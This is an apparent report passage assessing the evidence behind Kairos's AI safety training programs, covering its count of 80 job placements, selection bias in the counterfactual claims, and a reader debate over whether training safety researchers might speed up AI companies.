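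The figure of 80 is fairly convincing as a count of jobs. The manual check would remove most people the agent had included by mistake but would not add those it had missed, so the true number could well be higher. Kairos had trained more than 1,200 people by then, so 80 is about 7% of them, though many had taken part too recently to have found a job.

The count provides very little information about GCP, because Kairos did not break it down by program. SPAR and Pathfinder had been running under Kairos for much longer than GCP. Kairos may not have had full records of the students who attended GCP before the takeover, and the students who attended in the summer of 2026 had only had a few months to find work.

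It is also uncertain how many of the 80 would have taken such jobs anyway. Kairos acknowledged that this was harder to establish, but believed its programs were mainly responsible for a large fraction of the moves. It gave three reasons: it works with people at an early stage, many of them had not been in any other AI safety program, and it surveys participants before and after its programs.

These reasons have some merit, but selection is a serious problem for all of them. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people, roughly one in ten. Those accepted are likely to be unusually able and motivated, and some would have entered the field without SPAR. A survey at the end of a program can measure new enthusiasm, but not what participants would have done without the program. Kairos could learn more by comparing the later careers of applicants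 it narrowly accepted with those of applicants it narrowly rejected. The same comparison would work for GCP, which also selects its students from among applicants.

### Whether more people in the field is a good result

Another reader asked how Kairos would make sure the people it trained did not help AI companies move faster. If a shortage of safety work is holding a company back, more safety researchers could help it release products sooner.

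A university group organizer replied that safety is much more neglected than capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. The organizer argued that even a program that accidentally trained one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would therefore probably be worthwhile. The organizer thought Kairos's ratio was far better than that, and added that Kairos also trains people for policy work.

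The first reader was not satisfied, and asked what such one-to-one training would do in a field that needs nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. If the field had 90 of the first and 10 of the second, for example, adding ten of each would increase the first group by 11% and double the second. Safety work would grow faster, but companies might use it either to be more careful or to release stronger systems sooner. The reader wanted a solid program for encouraging people to leave jobs where they believed they were making things worse. The objection has less force for GCP than for SPAR, since GCP also introduces students to biosecurity and policy careers. But it applies to the count of 80 jobs, because Kairos did not name the employers or say whether they included safety teams at AI companies.

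No published survey or outside evaluation of GCP is known. Coefficient Giving has presumably seen more of the data than the public, but it is not impartial, since Kairos thanked it for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind the new plans. Kairos itself may produce more evidence. The new GCP Program Manager's duties include evaluating the workshops' impact, although the same person will also design and deliver them. Kairos also hopes to track what such programs achieve through Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants that it is piloting with other organizations.
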